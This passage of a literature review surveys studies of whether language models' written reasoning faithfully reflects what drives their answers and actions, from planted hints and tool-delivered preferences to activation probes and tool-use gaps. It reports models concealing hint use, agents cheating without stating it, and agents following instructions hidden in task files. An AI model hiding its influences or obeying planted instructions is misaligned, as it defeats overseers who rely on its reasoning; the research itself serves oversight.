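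Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, adapted the truncation test to robots under the name *action faithfulness*. They stop the reasoning after step *i*, force the robot to choose a movement *A_i*, and compare it with the movement *A* that it makes after complete reasoning:

action faithfulness at step *i* = ‖*A_i* − *A*‖₁

The right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the components of the two movements. A large value means that the remaining reasoning still had an effect. The value was notably low when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, so it would have moved in much the same way without reasoning. Duan and colleagues attribute this to having built the model on one that had learned to act without reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off partway apparently changed the movement more than leaving it out, so some of the measured effect may come from the oddness of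 half-finished reasoning.

The fastest version of the robot acts on reasoning from earlier moments while it is still generating new reasoning, which is a mild form of the stale-note problem. Its average success rate fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%, probably because the robot's written plan changed little from one moment to the next. On tasks that varied the layout of objects, the rate fell from 83% to 75%.

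Other work on robots measures agreement between stated reasoning and action, which is weaker than dependence. *Do What You Say* (2025) examines mismatches between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set a strict causal standard for self-driving models, under which overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, regardless of the road ahead. They judge this impractical to train for directly and instead reward text that is consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action. They also show that this consistency is necessary but not sufficient for meeting their standard.

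### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed, in whether the model could go on writing afterwards, and in what they measured:

| Experiment | Text changed | Model continues the reasoning? | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File locks, swap (Qwen3-8B) | All of it | No | Command | 43 of 114 pairs move the locked file |
| File locks, edit (both models) | Lock statements | No | Command | 1 pair changes |
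| General-knowledge questions | First step | Yes | Answer | At most 8% change |
| Mathematics questions | First step | Yes | Answer | At most 80% change |
| School arithmetic | One number | Yes | Answer | 3.9% follow the error |
| Hard arithmetic | One number | Yes | Answer | 64.5% follow the error |

Much of the variation among the question-answering results comes from how difficult the questions are. A model that can recall a country's capital is unlikely to depend on written reasoning to name it, but it can rarely do a long calculation without writing down intermediate results. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually depended less on their reasoning and that models depended on it less for easier addition problems.

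But difficulty does not explain the file-lock swap. The history stated the lock plainly and nothing had changed it, so the agent had nothing to work out, yet it followed the swapped text. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the robot results either. In a preliminary test by Trinh and colleagues on four groups of tasks, altering the reasoning did the most damage in the group where only language could tell the robot what to do. It did less damage in the group of long, mostly compound tasks, where the scene largely determined the goal. It seems to matter more whether the model has another source that settles the decision, such as its memory or the image, and whether it uses that source. Hard problems often lack such a source.

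The size of an edit matters less than what it changes. Jia and Mu varied numerical errors from adding one to more than doubling the number, which changed how often the model followed them by at most four percentage points within a task. On the hard arithmetic, the model followed numerical errors in 64.5% of cases and verbal ones, such as a confident claim about the wrong answer, in 18.6%. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. That split partly reflects the sample, in which fewer than 2,000 of 28,584 cases combined numerical errors with harder tasks.

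A numerical error on a hard problem carries into the next line of the calculation and then into the answer. The edited lock statements came after the agent had finished its plan, so the error could not affect the plan. The whole-text swap replaced the plan directly. In all three cases, the outcome changed when the alteration reached the conclusion and rarely changed otherwise.

It is harder to say whether actions depend on reasoning more than answers do. The results on hard arithmetic show that answers can depend on it heavily, so whether the outcome is an answer or an action can't fully explain the degree of dependence. The experiments on actions also tended to stop the model from writing anything more, so it couldn't correct the planted error, while the experiments by Khanzadeh and by Jia and Mu gave it a chance to do so. This difference confounds the comparison between answers and actions,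 and a fair test would have to allow the same opportunity for self-correction in both cases.

In a small comparison on one task, the lock-statement edit had a clear effect on Qwen3-8B's answer when the researchers asked whether the file was locked, but almost none on whether the agent moved the file. The answer was more sensitive because it concerned the fact that the edit had changed.

### Measuring dependence without rewriting the text

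Researchers can also leave the words alone and block the model's access to them. Jia and colleagues, whose two-path diagram separates the route through the reasoning from the direct one, compare the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning *C*, given the prompt *P*:

necessity = D_KL( p(answer | *P*, *C*) ‖ p(answer | *P*) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. A similar measure blocks the prompt instead, to show how much the model still takes from it directly. An alternative method calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change at each token and what share of that sensitivity falls on the reasoning.

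The researchers checked these measures on science questions with a planted hint that changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen3-8B to score higher on necessity. It did on the sensitivity measure but scored lower on the blocking measure, so they consider the blocking measure unreliable.

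That conclusion may be too harsh on the blocking measure, which tests whether reasoning is necessary. Acknowledging a hint makes reasoning more complete, but complete reasoning can still be unnecessary. Comparing the measure's results with those from actually replacing the text would be a more direct check.

Their training experiments suggest that a model's dependence on its reasoning comes partly from how developers train it. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems that included someone's guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the guess in the prompt came to affect the answer more than changing it in the reasoning. Three methods that limited what the model could learn through the direct path from prompt to answer mostly prevented this shift.

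### What transplanted reasoning leaves open

Replacing a model's reasoning shows that the model will act on the reasoning it is given. In an ordinary run, however, the model writes the reasoning itself after reading the history. It may already be likely to issue a particular command before it starts writing, and then write reasoning that leads to that command. A swap would still change this model's action if the new text outweighs that tendency. The experiment can therefore show that the reasoning is able to determine the action, but not when the model chose the action in an ordinary run or whether it would have chosen differently without writing any reasoning.

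The model also processes transplanted text afresh, with a different history in its context. This disrupts the extra route that *CASE* describes, which runs through the model's internal states. The result therefore concerns the visible words and can't show how much the original internal states contributed.

Inserting text can itself have side effects. Mouseli and Moayedi put each model's own reasoning back and got exactly the same results as before, so the insertion did no damage in their task. Trinh and colleagues made a similar check in a single situation, and the robot's first movement changed by up to about a quarter of its largest component. They did not measure how this change affects success, so the insertion may account for some of the damage they attribute to wrong object names.

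These doubts matter less when the text actually comes from someone else. Trinh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a person's corrections to a robot's reasoning raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. An attacker who can edit the same text could use that dependence to make the robot pick up the wrong object.

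## Influences on the action that the reasoning leaves out

Replacing an agent's reasoning with different text can show that the agent acts on what is written, but not what led it to write its reasoning or what else influenced the action. To check whether reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers add one, such as a hint, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Models often don't mention a simple hint that changed their answer. When using a hint takes several steps, they nearly always write out those steps or mention the hint.

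### The planted-cue test

In the test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again after the researcher adds a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the hint as an influence and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for example by making the answers in the worked examples follow a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the bias. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the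 view that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, because the prompt changes while the reasoning stays roughly constant. The reasoning may not stay constant, though, since a hint can change which arguments the model writes without being mentioned in them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to general exam questions and graduate-level science questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

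Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint and the scoring method both mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a model judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search plus judges |
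|---|---|---|
| "You selected this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The phrase search counted any text like "the professor believes", while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. If a model wrote "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then found other grounds for B, the phrase search would count it but the judge might not. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they attributed their answer to the professor's opinion only about half the time.

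DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in this study was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since then. Because rates can differ this much, a single rate is weak evidence of how complete a model's reasoning is in general.

A lucky guess can also be mistaken for the use of a hint that the reasoning leaves out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to this literature in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, a careless test would have counted those 16 as cases where the model used a hint and concealed it.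 Young's test is less exposed to this problem because its hints pointed to wrong answers and the models ran with random sampling turned off.

### Preferences that reach an agent through its tools

These hints all appear in the user's message, but an agent also reads emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where a hint appears. They gave 15 openly available models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with identical wording in both places. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the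 model had to infer it.

One judge read only the answer and decided whether it followed the preference. The same judge model separately read only the reasoning and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer, which is stricter than mentioning the preference. The main measure combines the two:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

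If half the answers follow the preference, and the intention to follow it appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no such intention in the reasoning.

All 15 models were less likely to say they intended to follow the preference when it came through a tool, and when they had to infer it from raw material. They adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often with tool results than with user messages, and about 5 points more often on average with raw material than with a plain summary. The models could generally understand the raw material, since the 11 that Gema and colleagues checked identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. The gap in stated intentions also remained when the summary and the raw material were about equally clear.

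Telling the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message.

Some of these apparent omissions may be coincidental matches between the answer and the preference. Each scenario appears once with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the preference half the time. The measured rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only scenarios in which the model was uncommitted when it had no information about the user, but a model can lean one way without committing. If preferences from tools influence answers less, more of the matches on that route would be coincidences, and there would be no influence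 to report. The experiment would then exaggerate the difference between the routes.

The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves and collected one response to it. The result therefore concerns how a model uses something it has just read, not how it behaves over a long series of its own actions.

### Hints that the reasoning carries without naming

A hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even if the reasoning never names it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes this the centre of its case against hint tests. Its first experiment reproduces the usual result: in three small models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hint came with reasoning that did not mention it. The paper then measures two effects. Let *x* be the question, *x_h* the question with the hint, and *c* and *c_h* the reasoning that the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability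 of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of *p*(*x_h*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c_h*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in a model's answer when the hint is added but the reasoning stays as the model wrote it without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the model sees no hint but keeps the reasoning that the hint produced. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when the metadata gave the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was subtler, with black squares marking the answer.

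The reasoning often helped cause the answer even though it left out the hint, as with the agent in the corridor, which wrote about the red tile because of a stray tip.

The paper also argues that much of the silence comes from compressing a complicated process into a short text. If so, a model should name the hint sooner or later if it gets enough attempts. The measure is the chance that at least one of *k* samples names it, out of *n* samples that switched to the hinted answer, *c* of which name the hint (*c* is a count here):

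1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. For the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 with 16 samples. The other two stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference for the other hints.

This is weak evidence that the stated reasoning is complete. If a model names the hint in 10 of 100 samples, the chance that at least one of 16 samples drawn from those 100 names it is about 84%. But a supervisor who has only the transcript of what the agent did will find the hint there 10% of the time. The flat curves for the other hints may mean that the model almost never names them.

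The automatic judge was also poor at finding acknowledgements, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The comparisons with other faithfulness tests gave the same results when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, but the judge's errors still make the rates uncertain.

### Why a simple hint needs no written reasoning

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before it outputs a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Any longer computation has to pass through the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimated a version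 of this limit for openly available models and found that it has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers, though a new architecture could raise it sharply.

A model needs almost no sequential computation to use the hint "a professor thinks the answer is A", because it only has to copy a letter. It can do this without writing the hint down, so whether it mentions the hint depends mostly on what it tends to report.

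METR tested this by making the clues harder. Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues, ranging from puzzles to plain statements of the answer. One clue was an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The reply said that adding 4 to the solution, which is 11, gives the target answer, 15. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, the researchers asked each model to decipher them without any. They classed a clue as requiring reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

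METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with clues that required reasoning. In only three of 21,272 runs, the written reasoning plausibly left out both the model's working and the fact that it was using a clue.

METR's standard is relaxed. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", it would accept reasoning in which the model says it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, wonders what 16 plus 7 is and answers 23. This reasoning includes all the working but gives a false account of where it came from. When judged by whether their reasoning mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR's result shows that models write out difficult reasoning, as the depth argument predicts, but not that they report what prompted it.

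METR argues that written reasoning is often enough for a supervisor to tell whether a model used a clue. A second model read the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and judged whether the answer came from a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the first model could use the clue without written reasoning. But the runs with clues involved problems the first model could not solve and an unusual prompt that pushed it to use clues, while the other runs involved problems it could solve. METR acknowledges that these differences may explain some of the detector's success.

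### Answering a question that nobody can answer

An agent can also mention an influence and still misdescribe its effect. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher on a later date, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal varied the evidence the models were shown and counted any answer as a commitment.

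With 40 cases about company shares, the agents committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. When the panel belonged to a different company, they committed 3.5% of the time. Aggarwal then tested whether the numbers themselves mattered, using 24 other cases:

| What the agent saw | Commitment |
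|---|---|
| A thin panel with a price, its recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| The full panel, genuine | 37.6% |
| The full panel, indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
| The full panel, every number taken from another date | 36.8% |

The extra indicators made the agents more willing to answer, whether the indicators were genuine or fabricated. Three Claude models account for almost all of this average effect. They committed to an answer 1.4% of the time with the thin panel and 40.3% of the time with either the genuine panel or the fully fabricated one. Four models never committed, although one of them mostly gave unreadable output, and three committed nearly every time. The rates also depended heavily on the cases. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the genuine full panels in this set and 86.1% of the heaviest panels in another.

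The reasoning mentions the panel but misdescribes its effect. One agent justified its forecast by saying that Bitcoin was in a "confirmed downtrend" and listing the panel's indicators, which came from the wrong date. Those numbers may explain why it predicted a fall, but not why it made a prediction at all, since it would probably have made one with other numbers.

Aggarwal cites the small change in stated probabilities as evidence that beliefs did not drive the rise in commitment. The probabilities' average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel, while commitment rose by almost 48 points. But an agent that answers "about 55%" has nearly said that the outcome is unpredictable. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. "Knowing but not acting" is a strong description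 of an agent that gives a client a probability near 50% instead of declining.

The more relevant belief is about whether the question can be answered. When Aggarwal told the agents to classify this before acting, they called the full-panel questions unpredictable 90% of the time. Counting the bare questions too, they went on to answer in only 4 of the 910 cases where they had written that judgement. The instruction to classify first cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. Unlike Gemma2 27B with its bandit scores, these agents acted on the judgement they had written. The instruction may also have hinted that declining was the right choice, since offering the word "unknowable" as an option suppressed the effect in Aggarwal's pilot runs.

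### Inferring the reason from the choices

When researchers haven't planted an influence, they have to infer what drives a model's choices from the choices themselves. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. After choosing, the model named the attribute that mattered most.

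For each model and topic, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here *d_f* is how many levels better A is than B on attribute *f*, and β_f is that attribute's weight, inferred from the model's choices. The "driver" of a choice is the attribute whose product β_f d_f most favours the option that the regression predicts. In a hypothetical example, the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for durability and 0.3 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than B on everything except safety, where it is two levels worse. The products are 1.5, −1.8, 0.4 and 0.3. If β₀ is zero, their sum is 0.4, so the regression predicts A, and efficacy is the driver. If the model chooses A but gives "durability" as the driver, that counts as a mismatch.

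On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named drove the choice in only 61.0% of cases. Freedman and Toni conclude that models have limited access to what drives their decisions. They use the term "superficial belief" for a stable tendency in behaviour that the model can only partly report.

The 61.0% match rate makes the models look worse than they are. The driver always favours the option that the regression predicts. When that prediction is wrong, about 20% of the time, a sensible reason for the model's actual choice cannot match the driver. This could account for about half of the mismatches. Others occur when attributes are nearly tied. When the researchers used the driver of the choice the model actually made, the mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases with the closest attributes and 11% in the quarter with the clearest driver.

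A more convincing test used 314 cases in which the model named one attribute as the reason for its actual choice and the regression identified another. Removing the regression's attribute from the problem changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The named attribute was therefore often not the main influence on the choice, though it frequently had some influence.

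The models wrote their reasons after making their choices, so the written reasons could not have caused those choices. The experiment tests how well models report on themselves more than whether they act on a hypothesis. The models were also fairly small. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better for more capable models. Such models may be more consistent, but they don't necessarily describe their reasons more accurately.

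### From single answers to long tasks

A long task usually requires written reasoning, but an influence on one of its steps can be as simple as a hint. The agent in the corridor may have to write a good deal to solve a level, but it can follow a stray line recommending the red tile without any written reasoning. The hint results therefore plausibly carry over to simple preferences at any point in a long task, such as which supplier to favour or which file to trust. They carry over much less well to influences that require planning to act on, because METR's experiment suggests that the planning would show up in the text.

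Simple influences do affect agents in long tasks. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) hid both information needed for the task and an unrelated instruction, such as creating a marker file, where agents would come across them during 89 computer tasks. After seeing the unrelated instruction, GPT-5.5 carried it out 73% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 6%. Carrying it out left files behind, so an observer could detect it without reading any reasoning. An influence that only changes which ordinary command the agent runs leaves no such trace.

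There is less evidence on whether agents mention such influences over many steps. Gema and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which agents using tools over several steps could come across files that let them cheat. The agents' reasoning contained an explicit rationale for cheating in 72% of the episodes where they cheated, leaving 28% without one. The 72% rate is higher than in many of the hint tests, as one would expect if the agents had to work out how to cheat.

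## Beliefs read from the model's activations

An agent's activations may contain information that its reasoning leaves out. Several studies from 2026 trained probes that recover a more accurate belief than the one the model reports when asked. They also found that models often fail to act on either belief. But the most detailed of these studies mainly tested models that had to act without writing any reasoning.

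### Three games with a hidden fact

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on games in which a good move depends on something the player can't see:

- **Matrix games.** Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds.
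- **Generalized Kuhn Poker.** Three players each hold one private card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among those who haven't folded wins.
- **The Chameleon.** Four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which one is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose a move. They then trained a linear probe to estimate the hidden fact from the activations *h*:

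estimate = softmax(*W h* + *b*)

The softmax turns the output into probabilities, and *W* and *b* are learned during training. Of the 4,000 matrix games, 65% were used for training, 15% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

The model reported its belief in response to a separate prompt, which gave it the same game record but asked about the hidden fact instead of asking for a move, for example "which card is the Player 0 most likely to have?" Its answer was therefore not in the context when it chose its move.

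### Decoded and reported beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues compared the two kinds of belief on five hidden facts. The decoded belief was more accurate on four of them: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own).

The exception was the secret word, for which the model's reported belief was better than the belief read from its activations. The researchers decided that a trained probe for words would have to be too complex, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own vectors for the 16 words. This method is weaker than a trained probe, which probably explains the exception.

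The other four comparisons favour the probe, because it learned from labelled games while the model got a question and no examples. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief. In the matrix games, for example, the researchers drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1. If the opponent plays A in the first round, the observed frequency of A is 100%, but the best estimate of that probability is two-thirds. A probe can learn this correction from its training games, but nobody told the model how the opponents were drawn.

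A probe might also compute the hidden fact from a record of the game stored in the activations, even if the model had not. Sobotka and colleagues checked this for Llama's matrix games by training the same kind of linear classifier directly on the payoffs, past moves and other facts in the prompt. This classifier did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, although the probe could recover both. The model had therefore done some of the computation needed for those two facts, but the control doesn't show whether it had done any for the opponent's strategy.

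The activations generally predicted the model's reported belief better than they predicted the truth. So the report was related to what the model computed before its move, and it isn't obvious that the model believes the more accurate estimate. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a belief by its effect on behaviour, whether or not it is correct. By that definition, the model believes whichever estimate it acts on.

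### Drift over repeated play

In some matrix games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44, and each B should multiply them by 0.72/0.37, or 1.95. Starting from even odds, a single A lowers the probability of the first type to 31%. These factors are the same in every round.

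Sobotka and colleagues correlated the changes in the models' decoded beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. The beliefs followed the rule fairly well at first, but the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two. In the matrix games, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount early on and by too little later.

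Some of this drift may come from the probe, which uses a single linear formula even as the odds become more extreme. But the agent's reported beliefs, which don't involve the probe, also drifted. In a long task, both the beliefs read from an agent's activations and those it reports may therefore respond too weakly to new evidence.

### From belief to move

The models would have earned more in about 95% of matrix games if they had always played the best move given the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy. With two moves to choose from, this figure mostly measures how often the decoded belief pointed to the better move, not how often the models chose the worse one. Suppose A earns 6 points on average and B earns 4. A model that plays A with probability 0.9 has an expected payoff of 5.8, so always playing A would count as an improvement even though the model already plays A most of the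 time.

The size of the lost payoff is more informative. Llama scored 34.4 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100. It would have scored about 97.5 by acting on the decoded belief. A model that picked the better move 67% of the time, regardless of the stakes, would score about the same as Llama. The models would also have earned more by best responding to the beliefs they reported, and that result doesn't depend on a probe.

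However, many of these games required no belief about the opponent. In Sobotka and colleagues' example prompt, B earns more than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if it plays B). When all payoffs are drawn independently at random, half of the games have a move that is better whatever the opponent does. A model that doesn't choose that move has failed to read or compare the payoffs, which is a different problem from ignoring a belief.

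The models were also biased towards one answer letter. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, the probabilities it gave B were lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A rather than the option listed first.

To test whether the decoded belief influenced the move, Sobotka and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations. This was meant to shift the belief toward an opponent with a different strategy or a stronger card. They then checked whether the model's moves came closer to those it made when the opponent actually had that strategy or card. In the matrix games, the moves came closer in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The effect was near chance for gpt-oss-20b in poker and for all models in The Chameleon,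 where the steering used the weaker word-matching method. The decoded belief therefore has some influence on the move, but steering is not reliable.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more and reduced the bias towards A, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. A model can therefore respond to a written belief without working out what to do about it. The file-lock agents also kept moving locked files when they had a correct table of the locks.

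Models can also play well when a probe finds little evidence in their activations of a belief about the opponent. In one version of the matrix games, Llama made the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, although the type was harder to decode than in easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have chosen its moves directly from the history and payoffs, without first working out the type.

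### When the model is allowed to reason

The prompt for the main matrix games told the model to reply with "only the letter of your chosen action", so it couldn't write out a hypothesis or compare the payoffs in text before choosing. The results therefore show how poorly some models turn information into a move when they can't write anything in between, but not that agents ignore the hypotheses they write before acting.

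An appendix covers GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. They reported more accurate beliefs than the first three models in almost all scenarios, drifted more slowly from Bayes' rule and mostly lacked the bias towards a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its beliefs about the opponent in its reasoning. These results suggest that writing out reasoning before answering helps, although the two models differ from the first three in many other ways.

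The payoff comparison in the appendix covers only GPT-5.4 mini, which did not use a scratchpad, so it is still unknown how often the reasoning models failed to act on their beliefs. Acting on its reported belief would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three.

### Knowing when to call a tool

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, applied the same idea to whether to use a tool, a decision agents make constantly. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it answered incorrectly at least once in ten attempts without it.

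The models called the tool unnecessarily or failed to call it when they needed it in 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator when it didn't need to, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to use it when it should have.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call the tool. In most of the errors they traced in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. They conclude that the models recognise the need but fail to act on it.

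That conclusion is too strong for the arithmetic problems. A model can get a problem right or wrong without having a belief about whether it will. Problems with long sums or large numbers are visibly harder, so a probe could predict failure from the length of the problem alone. Cheng and colleagues note that need is easier to decode when difficulty is visible. A classifier trained on the text of the problems, like the control in the games study, would help show whether the probe detects more than visible difficulty.

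They also found that the two probes' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the late layers, where the model is about to produce its next token. They think this explains the gap. But in their arithmetic counts, the correlation between need and tool use is only between −0.07 and 0.22, depending on the model. Probes trained on two barely related labels will probably point in different directions whatever happens inside the model.

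Steering along the tool-call direction reversed at least 94% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction, and they acknowledge that their evidence about it is only correlational.

In another test, the models had to say whether they needed the tool ("yes" or "no") before answering the question. These are the arithmetic results:

| Model | Tool use doesn't match need (not asked) | Correlation of yes/no answer with need | Tool use doesn't match yes/no answer |
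|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 0.20 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 0.23 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 0.07 | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.0% | 0.23 | 19.6% |

The models' answers were weak evidence of whether they needed the calculator, but the models usually acted in line with them. An exception was Qwen3-4B, which went against its answer 36% of the time on the factual questions. Asking the question also changed the models' decision on 18 to 49% of the problems. The written answer may have influenced the decision, but the extra question could also have changed it, and nobody tested this by swapping "yes" for "no" in the answer.

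Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, came closer to testing the written statement. They used a probe to predict which tasks a model would fail without a tool, then started the model's reply with a sentence matching the prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Across six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The Qwen models generally followed the sentence, while the Llama models partly ignored it. Because the sentence states a plan as well as a belief, the result fits the earlier evidence that agents tend to follow their stated conclusions.

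When Sun and colleagues told the Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool, the models often wrote that they would call one but never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. *ASA* (2026) points out that a tool call requires an exact string in a strict format, so a model can be disposed to call a tool and still fail to call it. Such a failure is closer to an error in execution than to disregard for a belief.

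### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The standing objection to all these studies is that a model may not use what a probe decodes. This objection covers two concerns that need different controls.

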